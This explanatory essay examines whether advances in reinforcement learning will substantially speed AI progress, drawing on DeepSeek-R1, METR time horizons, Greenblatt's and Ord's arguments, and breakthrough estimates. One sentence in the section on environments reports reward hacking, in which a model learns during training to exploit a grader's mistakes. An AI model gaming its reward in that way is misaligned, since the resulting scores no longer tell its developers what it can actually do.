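# Will advances in reinforcement learning substantially speed up AI progress?

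## Reinforcement learning in language models, and how the speed of progress is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks and making rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers had used it for years on games such as Go and StarCraft II. Since late 2024, AI companies have put a growing share of their effort into applying it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Those models soon became much better at mathematics and programming, which raised the question of whether further advances in RL would make overall AI progress substantially faster than in the years before.

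Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better RL would help keep AI progress on its existing trend but probably not raise it far above that trend. The philosopher Toby Ord thought that one more tenfold increase in RL training might bring another jump, but that further gains would then cost too much. The company Mechanize expected far more, predicting in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that training across thousands of varied tasks would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

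### One training step

A language model first learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that has broad knowledge and can write code. But pretraining rewards code that resembles what people have written, whether or not it runs.

RL adds a test of whether the model's code works. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a messy list of dates. The task, its setting and its check together make up an environment. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A program runs each attempt against a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing. This reward is called verifiable because an automatic check produces it, so nobody has to read the code.

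The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of what happens next in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step of its training took 32 questions and sampled 16 rollouts for each. The training then compared every rollout with the others on the same question, by computing a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

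Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If 4 of the 16 attempts at the date function pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. To prevent sudden large changes, the method caps the credit an update can get for changing the probability of any single rollout, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek repeated this step 10,400 times.

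If only 1 attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, and that one success has a large effect on the update. If all 16 pass because the task is much too easy, or none do because it is much too hard, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the method, lists this among the original method's weaknesses. Training therefore needs a supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and these tasks must get harder as the model improves.

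### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, meaning a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose smoothly both with more RL during training and with more time to think on each problem. The second effect is called inference scaling, and it complicates every later comparison because a reasoning model's score depends on how much computation it uses to answer as well as on its training.

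DeepSeek's experiment isolated the effect of RL more cleanly. The company applied RL directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of human reasoning, and rewarded only a correct final answer in the right format. Average accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew longer during training, and the model began checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. DeepSeek did not reward these behaviours directly, but longer, self-correcting answers were right more often, so the training updates made them more common.

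### What "advances in RL" can mean

People who disagree about RL are sometimes talking about different things, and the phrase covers at least four.

The simplest way to advance RL is to use more compute, running the same method with more rollouts and more training steps. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor, o1. Early RL runs were small, which left a lot of room to scale up. The research group Epoch AI cited an estimate by Ege Erdil that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of R1, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Partly for this reason, Erdil predicted that AI progress would accelerate in 2025.

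Better algorithms extract more learning from the same compute. The group comparison above is an example. The earlier standard method, PPO, used a second model to estimate how well the model being trained should do on a task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that estimate with the group's average reward, which removed the need for a second model.

Developers can improve environments by making more of them, making them more varied or closer to real work, or making their checks harder to fool. DeepSeek refused to let a neural network grade its reasoning tasks because it had seen that, in long runs, the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Environments are also hard to classify as compute or data. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), Greenblatt suggested that the cost looks like more training compute if AI systems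 generate the environments, and like buying data if thousands of people build them by hand. A company can keep buying more data, but data does not multiply the value of its compute in the way a better algorithm does.

Finally, someone might find a new learning method, as different from current RL as pretraining was from what came before it. Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs of that size in about twenty years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He left reasoning models off the list. He was sceptical that compute or environments would produce a jump in progress, but estimated that trend-breaking discoveries occur very roughly once per decade.

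### Effective compute, and a yardstick for gains

Researchers compare these different advances by converting them into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new algorithm lets a company achieve the same result with a third of the compute, the company's effective compute triples without any new chips.

In May 2025, Greenblatt estimated the normal pace of AI progress. He expected the compute in the largest training runs to grow about 3.5x a year, because spending was rising about 2.6x a year and each dollar bought about 1.35x as much computation as the year before. He guessed that methods were improving by 4.5x a year. This is higher than the 3x Epoch AI had measured for predicting text, because RL and better data can improve a model's practical work without improving its predictions. The product of the two rates is about 16x effective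 compute a year.

Since the gains multiply, a one-time gain of $g$ is worth $\log g / \log 16$ years of ordinary progress. A 4x gain is worth half a year, because two 4x gains multiply to 16x. A doubling is worth three months, and a 10x gain is worth ten months. Greenblatt said he estimated the 4.5x by eye, so the conversion is rough, but it does not depend much on his guess. With Epoch AI's figures of 4.5x for compute and 3x for methods, the annual total is 13.5x, and a 4x gain is worth a little over six months.

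A change that feels enormous inside a company can thus amount to only months of progress on this scale, and even the arrival of reasoning models did. Epoch AI estimated that on a few mathematics and science benchmarks the change was worth roughly 10x pretraining compute, and it probably took less than 20% more training compute. Ten months of progress is a large gain for so little extra compute, but it is a generous estimate of RL's contribution. RL works especially well on these benchmarks, and in the one model family where Epoch AI could separate the effect of RL from that of letting the model think longer, about half of the gain came from longer thinking.

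### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Two measures of what comes out appear throughout the debate.

The evaluator METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time $t$ grows:

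$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The horizon is $h$, the point where the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that the model can work alone for that long or do every job of that length, though people often read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. This makes them very similar to the tasks companies use for RL, so a rising horizon is better evidence about coding than about work in general.

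METR's chart measures the speed of progress more reliably than it measures any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human task times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The slope can still mislead in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on the chart. METR also ran short of long tasks, and warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It responded with new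 evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

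$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from the published scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The level means nothing in itself, but a steeper line over time does mean faster progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the underlying method, names the detection of sudden accelerations as one of its uses. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. An advance that helped only with mathematics and code should show up less strongly in ECI than on METR's chart, which makes the two worth reading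 together.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or self-reinforcement

"Substantially speed up" could mean three different things. RL might produce a one-time jump, after which progress continues at its old rate. It might permanently raise the rate of progress. Or progress might keep accelerating, because each better model shortens the time to the next improvement.

Greenblatt's figures can illustrate each case. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. The examples here start from a model with a one-hour horizon and treat the 210-day rate as the trend. A 4x gain in effective compute, equivalent to half a year of progress, would immediately multiply the horizon by about 1.8. With a steeper slope, the horizon would double every 135 days instead. With self-reinforcement, the first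 doubling would take 210 days and each later one would take 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon in hours | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 1 | 3.3 | 11 | 37 | 124 |
| One-time 4x gain | 1.8 | 6.1 | 20 | 68 | 226 |
| Steeper slope | 1 | 6.5 | 42 | 277 | 1,800 |
| Self-reinforcing | 1 | 3.5 | 17 | 128 | 2,480 |

One good year for RL would do little to show which of these paths progress is following. After one year, the horizon would be 6.1 hours with the jump and 6.5 hours with the steeper slope, which are nearly impossible to tell apart given how uncertain any single horizon is. Self-reinforcement is even harder to spot, since it barely departs from the trend in the first year and overtakes the other paths only in the fourth. Taken literally, it implies infinitely many doublings within 2,100 days, so growth would have to slow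 below this path before then.

Sustaining the steeper slope would also require more from RL than it seems. If the horizon keeps its old relation to effective compute, doubling every 135 days requires effective compute to grow by about 75x a year instead of 16x. RL would have to supply an extra gain of nearly 5x every year, on top of everything that already drives the trend. A single batch of excellent environments would produce a one-time jump, so companies would have to find something equally good each year to sustain the steeper slope.

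One-time jumps in progress can also be large. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that very fast progress from RL might have led to an 8-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Going from there to 8 hours would take about a year of progress at the historical rate, or a one-time gain of about 18x in effective compute.

RL could start a self-reinforcing process if models build the environments that train their successors, or if they take over more of the research itself. Greenblatt thought the first loop could in principle bend the trend upwards, though he expected it to build gradually. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March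 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explaining most of the difference. So far this is a steeper trend, which would become self-reinforcing if the faster models shortened the next doubling as well.

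## The argument that better reinforcement learning is already part of the trend

In 2025, people who expected RL to produce a jump in AI progress often argued that companies had put a lot of compute into RL but had trained on poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly. With good ones, they argued, the same compute would achieve far more. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress* (July 2025), Greenblatt recalled why he had taken the idea of a jump seriously himself. RL compute was still small, so companies had room to increase it, and OpenAI seemed to have concentrated on problems that a model answers in one turn instead of software work that takes many steps. Some large pretraining runs also seemed to have gone wrong for more or less accidental reasons, which companies might soon fix.

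By September he thought a jump unlikely, and his post for Redwood Research explains why. The argument has four steps:

1. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, and each of them looks very large to the people working on it.
2. Better RL, including better environments, was already one of the advances behind progress in late 2024 and 2025.
3. When a company puts more effort into RL, it takes that effort from other work that was nearly as productive.
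4. Further improvements in RL should therefore keep progress on its trend, and probably won't lift it far above.

Greenblatt calls this "priced in", a term investors use for good news that a share price already reflects. He also argued that a lack of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown, because the trend has always needed a supply of them. A promising idea is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up. He did not claim that the trend must continue. The advances could run out, or the curve could flatten or steepen on its own.

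### Many small advances, or a few large ones

The best test of the first step comes from pretraining, where there is a longer record. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the source of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They swapped components of a small modern language model for older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps less than doubled the compute needed. The gains also overlapped, since making all the swaps together multiplied the compute needed by only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

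That overlap supports Greenblatt's point about insiders. A team that measures the gain from its own advance in isolation, then adds it to the gains from other teams' advances, will expect more progress than the company gets.

The rest of the study fits his view less well. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy accuracy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which took more compute. When they extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x. The switch to transformers and a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

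A straight line on a chart doesn't require a steady supply of new ideas, because the benefit of one rare idea can grow as companies spend more on compute. With compute growing about 4x a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year without any further invention.

These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters and the 2023 numbers are a long extrapolation. The study also covers only the period before RL became important. But if RL behaves like the transformer did, its benefits will arrive over several years as companies scale it up, which would look like a trend. Greenblatt's conclusion could then be right even though his account of where trends come from is partly wrong. The trend would also be more fragile than he suggests, because it would depend on one or two ideas and rising compute, and would slow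 down when compute stopped rising.

### RL's part in the progress of 2024 and 2025

Greenblatt said he expected that RL was already driving progress, but he offered little direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provided better evidence by fitting different curves to four measures of capability. On three of them (ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

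The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a rough control. It is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Companies haven't aimed their RL at anything much like this, and Epoch AI found no acceleration there. We would expect this if RL caused the speed-up elsewhere, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

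RL was very probably one of the causes of the speedup, but its exact share is unknown. Companies increased RL, let models think for longer and gave them more compute per question within the same few months, and Epoch AI couldn't separate these changes. The timing also doesn't quite fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the rate of improvement in the combined benchmark record rose by 1.95x, with a best estimate of April 2024 for the change, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. I would not treat the month as precise, because a bent line fitted to a sudden jump has to start rising before the jump.

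This evidence supports Greenblatt's second step but makes his conclusion harder to interpret, because RL is part of the trend partly by having sped it up. Greenblatt reported a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, well below the 185 days of 2024, though he thought a single bump from OpenAI's o3 could explain it. In September he wrote that on-trend progress would bring month-long tasks within reach in three years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that takes about six doublings, or one about every 175 days, compared with 210 days over the long run. His baseline therefore already included some of the recent speed-up. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said he had thought progress in 2025 was especially fast, partly because RL offered easy gains. Even to sustain that pace through RL, companies would have to keep finding gains as good as the easy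 early ones.

A commenter on the September post agreed with its conclusion but was uneasy about relying on METR's chart. The commenter said that the trend is noisy, that it covers only about two years if one leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose measurements are especially poor, and that it isn't a great measure of what people care about. The commenter contrasted it with better-established trends such as Moore's law, and thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up.

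The short record is the more serious problem. Errors in the human task times, for example, barely change the slope, according to ErnestScribbler's check. But a two-year trend reflects only the kinds of advance that happened during those two years. That includes better environments, which companies were acquiring throughout, but not the kind of advance that happens once a decade.

### Moving effort into RL

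Suppose companies really did start taking environments much more seriously in late 2025. Greenblatt's reply was that the people and money had to come from somewhere, and that companies had been shifting their priorities in this way all along. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the work they give up. If a company moves a share $s$ of its research effort into RL, and RL is $k$ times as productive as the work it replaces, progress speeds up by a factor of

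$$1 + s(k - 1)$$

If each unit of research effort contributes independently, moving a fifth of all effort to work that is 25% more productive makes progress only 5% faster. To double the rate of progress, the new work would have to be six times as productive as the old.

Something like a sixfold difference had occurred shortly before, when reasoning models brought a large gain for little extra training compute, even though such a difference sounds implausible in a well-run company. Before September 2024, RL on language models was evidently a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and most companies had not yet acted on it. Another commenter on the Redwood Research post said that an argument modelled on efficient markets is doubtful where companies are short of people and of ways to test ideas. Greenblatt's third step is much more likely to hold for a method every company already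 knows about, which by late 2025 included RL on software tasks.

Even a known method can stay underfunded if companies can't expand it quickly. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be perhaps a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies already had an industrial process for buying compute but nothing similar for environments. The returns to extra environments could therefore stay unusually high for some time. But the same bottleneck would prevent companies from getting all those returns at once, which points to a period of somewhat faster progress rather than a sudden jump.

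To judge whether companies had only just begun to do RL well, one commenter used the history of chatbots to estimate how long a new method takes to master. After OpenAI showed what was possible, Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google took more than two years, and its first model clearly at the frontier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already made heavy use of RL. By analogy, companies would learn to do RL well in about two years, in 2026 or 2027.

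This guess is reasonable, but it rests on very few cases. It measures how long followers took to catch a leader, and the leader may need a different amount of time to get the most out of its own method. It also estimates the timing of the gains but not their size. If skill at RL improves steadily over two years, that is the kind of improvement that keeps a trend going.

By July 2025, some evidence already pointed against a large, easy gain. Greenblatt found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 somewhat weaker than he would have expected if RL on multi-step software work made a massive difference. He had also come to think that OpenAI trained o3 on software engineering more than he had first assumed, without especially large gains.

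Evidence from early 2026 supports the commenter's view better. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's task suite had 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The timing fits a two-year learning period, but it also fits other explanations, including better pretraining, so it doesn't show how much improvement companies had been missing in RL.

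### Botched training runs

Greenblatt agreed that companies had been mishandling their largest training runs, but he expected them always to lose some efficiency this way. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its maximum scale, often on a new cluster of chips, while it is hiring quickly and rushing to release models. By the time its engineers have learned to train well at one scale, they are trying to train at a larger one. The existing trend already includes these losses, so he did not share the related hope that progress would surge once companies stopped making these mistakes.

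He also put a limit on what a company could gain by fixing them. If a botched run did worse than a clean run a quarter of its size, the company could do the smaller run until it had solved the problems. So the loss should rarely exceed 4x, or about half a year of progress.

This bound holds only if the company knows that something is wrong and the smaller run would avoid it. A mistake that everybody makes without noticing could do more harm. For example, influential guidance from 2020 led developers to make their models too large for the amount of data they used. The error did little harm at the scale of the original experiments and grew worse with more compute, so a small trial run would not have exposed it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that correcting it was worth about 3.7x at 2023 scale, assuming that developers had been following the guidance. That is close to Greenblatt's limit,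 even though an unnoticed mistake like this could have exceeded it. One case can't rule out a larger unnoticed mistake in RL, but it makes 4x look like a sensible guess.

The possibility of botched runs also makes evidence about RL harder to interpret. xAI appeared to scale up its RL a great deal in 2025, but the results did not suggest a jump. Greenblatt gave this little weight because xAI might have done it badly. He may well have been right, but anyone who expects a jump can give the same explanation for any disappointing run.

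### How often breakthroughs come

Greenblatt's main concession is that a large enough discovery would break the trend. He estimates about one such discovery per decade, based on only two cases in about 20 years. These are deep learning and generative pretraining, and he put a "maybe" beside the second. He was sympathetic to anything from one in 7 years to one in 20. Changing what counts gives the same range, from one in 20 years for deep learning alone to one in about 7 if reasoning models are added to the original two.

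If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate of one every $T$ years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-3/T}$$

| Average gap between breakthroughs | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 13% | 35% |
| 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 20 years | 5% | 14% |

Someone who fully accepts the argument about trends should still see about a one in four chance of a break in the trend within three years. Greenblatt gave this as part of his reason for not ruling out the automation of AI research within a few years, though he noted that a breakthrough might not be enough by itself.

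The table also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Two events in 20 years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from one every 3 years or so to one every 80 or so. The three-year chance could be as high as 66% or as low as 4%. People's intuitions vary even more. One commenter on Greenblatt's July post guessed 8% a year for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, perhaps through models that keep learning while in use. Another put the chance at about 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, because such methods would probably require architecture changes that take a long time to get right. Over three years, those rates come to 22% and 1%.

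None of these figures is specific to RL. A commenter on the September post pointed out that both of Greenblatt's examples owed a lot to hardware, because AlexNet moved neural networks onto graphics chips and large-scale pretraining linked thousands of those chips together. If that pattern holds, the next break may come from a new way to use compute, and a better RL algorithm would matter mostly for how much compute it can use.

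### New RL methods that might be breakthroughs

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, make the most ambitious proposal. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. The supply of human writing is limited, and they believe that progress from imitating it is already slowing. An agent that acts in the world constantly produces new data, and the data improves as the agent does. They expect experience eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in VentureBeat, *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*).

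The paper proposes a research direction and reports no new experiment, so its support comes from earlier systems. Silver's game-playing programs are a strong precedent, but games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Part of the proposal is already ordinary practice. DeepSeek-R1 learned from its own attempts at mathematics problems, and companies have been extending that approach ever since, so this part belongs to the trend. Continual learning, in which an agent keeps improving from its experience after release, could break the trend. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round that *Learning from experience* (2026) puts at around one billion dollars. With that funding, someone will test the idea properly, but there is no result yet.

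DiscoRL has demonstrated more, but on a narrower question. People normally write the rule that turns rewards into changes in a model, as DeepSeek's researchers did when they chose to compare each rollout with its group. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine find the rule. Agents learned to play games using a candidate rule, and an outer training process adjusted the rule based on how well the agents then performed. The resulting rule used predictions that nobody had specified, including predictions of when large rewards were coming.

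Disco57, the version the system discovered on Atari games, beat the rules people had designed for that benchmark. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, an average over the middle half of its normalised results. Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to discover it, such as NetHack. A second version, Disco103, was discovered on a more varied set of environments and performed even better.

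That last result matters most for the speed of progress. If learning rules improve as researchers add environments and compute, then a company can scale RL research itself instead of waiting for someone to have a good idea. But an agent can easily play a game millions of times, and it gets a score as it plays. A language model may work on a software task for hours before it gets any reward, so a rule that is excellent for Atari might be useless there. Oh and colleagues conclude only that automated methods may lead the design of RL algorithms in the future.

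The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about 8x in small experiments, and it grew with scale. A new RL method with the same potential should beat current methods on a language model with equal compute, and its lead should widen as compute increases. A single impressive score would not be enough evidence, because the method's advantage could disappear at larger scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might perform poorly in small tests but well at larger scale.

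### What would count against the argument

The claim that better RL is already part of the trend can become impossible to refute. If RL improves greatly and progress stays on trend, defenders can say the trend already included the improvement. If progress speeds up, they can credit one of the rare breakthroughs that Greenblatt allowed for. And if forecasters redraw the trend every year to include the latest models, even a large speedup may not appear far above it.

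Greenblatt avoided this at least once by making his prediction in advance. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, he predicted that it would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours and said that more than 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3 in about four months, would be far above trend. The result was 2 hours 17 minutes. This was a good test because OpenAI had reportedly focused GPT-5 on practical software work, where there was good reason to expect a jump, but it covered only one model. By April 2026 several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and Redwood Research published his higher estimate of how well RL works, although he expected larger pretraining runs to account for much of the coming year's speed.

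A statistical test for acceleration would be of limited use. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the rate had not changed, their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a real doubling has a prior probability of 20% and the method never misses one, 100 cases would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability only to 40%. Their threshold also required the rate to double, so the 1.95x increase in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, fell just short.

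A speed-up would also have to last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was temporary and will end as companies run out of room to scale RL. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every 7 months, AI would end up about two years ahead of the old trend. During those two years, it would be hard to tell the temporary speed-up from a permanent one.

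Only the companies can run the most informative experiment. They could train the same base model twice on the same compute budget, once with last year's RL methods and environments and once with this year's, and work out how much extra compute the older set would need to match the newer one. If RL alone began to add another 5x or so each year, about as much as Greenblatt attributed to all improvements in method together, while pretraining and everything else kept improving at their usual rates, then better RL would be raising the trend and his argument would be wrong.

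## How much capability extra reinforcement learning compute buys

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025, revised that November) is the best-known estimate of how much capability extra RL compute adds without any improvement in method. He concluded that it adds much less than the same increase in inference compute, and far less than the same increase in pretraining compute.

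### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord used two OpenAI charts that show o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with RL compute and with thinking time. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord inferred that each covers about a hundredfold range, and OpenAI later released a labelled version that confirmed this.

With 100x more inference, accuracy goes from about 20% to about 80%. With 100x more RL, it goes only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds a constant number of percentage points, about 30 for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord rounds this to a slope half as steep. If RL compute grows by a factor $k_{\text{RL}}$, the increase in inference that gives the same gain is then

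$$k_{\text{inference}} = \sqrt{k_{\text{RL}}}$$

Using 10x more RL compute improves performance about as much as using 3x more inference compute, and 10,000x more RL compute is equivalent to 100x more inference compute. Raising performance from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly 10,000x more RL compute.

The evidence for the inference side of this comparison is fairly solid. Ord found the same climb from 20% to 80% for 100x more inference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and similar slopes for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The evidence for RL comes from one company and one competition. OpenAI's chart for o3 extends that evidence, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000x increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

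Ord also compared finished models. o3, trained with ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. Any other improvements OpenAI made between the two models also helped o3, so this comparison tends to overstate RL's effect. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, one in software engineering and one in science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received, so this result doesn't test the rule.

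Percentage scores flatten as they approach 100%, which could distort the comparison. Converting each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes the upper limit. The inference gain becomes 2.77 and the RL gain 1.37, or 0.49 times the inference gain. Ord's factor of two still holds, and the result is slightly closer to two than before. Flattening is a bigger problem for predictions about the future. A model that scores 88% on the AIME can gain only 12 more points, so a chart of AIME scores will show the gains from RL running out even if the model keeps improving on harder problems.

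### From a hundred to a million

Ord combined several estimates to compare RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100x more pretraining compute. Andy Jones, studying board games in 2021, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, writing for Epoch AI in 2023, estimated that matching the gain from 100x more training compute takes about 1,000x more inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as inference, so matching one GPT-sized step through RL would take about 1,000,000x more RL compute.

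| Link in the chain | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 100x inference moves a benchmark from 20% to 80% | Measured, on several models and benchmarks |
| 10,000x RL does the same | Read from OpenAI's charts, for one competition |
| 10x RL equals 3x inference elsewhere | Measured from o1 to o3, assumed from o3 to GPT-5 |
| 100x pretraining equals 1,000x inference | Estimated by others, partly on board games |
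| 100x pretraining equals 1,000,000x RL | Inferred by combining the links above |

Ord called the result an educated guess. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a later check of the fourth link, estimating that one order of magnitude of training compute is worth about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. That makes 100x training worth about 630x inference, and the final figure about 400,000x. Ord used 100,000x in a later comment. The difference hardly matters for his purposes, because no company can increase its total training compute by any of these factors.

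The chain's weakness is that it combines exchange rates from very different systems. MIRI also found that the rate depends on the task, so a single number for all of AI leaves out a lot of variation. Larger models gained more per token on harder and longer problems.

"A million times" also makes RL sound nearly worthless, which is misleading. The chain implies that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, so multiplying RL by $k$ is worth multiplying pretraining by $k^{1/3}$. A commenter on the original post, *How well does RL scale*, guessed that the true ratio would turn out to be between 1.5 and 2. Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute normally grows 16x a year turns these ratios into months of ordinary progress:

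| Orders of magnitude of RL per order of pretraining | Gain from 3.5x RL | Gain from 10x RL | Gain from 10,000x RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 1.8 months | 3.3 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 2.7 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 6.6 months | 27 months |

Scaling RL up from almost nothing could therefore have added one or two years of progress. If RL compute then grows at the same 3.5x a year as the largest training runs, it contributes perhaps two to four months of progress each year. This is a useful part of the trend, but it can't repeat the initial boost. In November, Ord raised his forecast from one more jump to "another jump or two" from a further 10x or 100x increase in RL compute.

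### One bit for a long rollout

Ord had already proposed a reason for RL's inefficiency in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens before getting a single pass-or-fail reward.

The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already predict much about the next token from the text before it, so Ord estimates that it learns at most about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4's parameters could store about 3 bits for each token of its training data.

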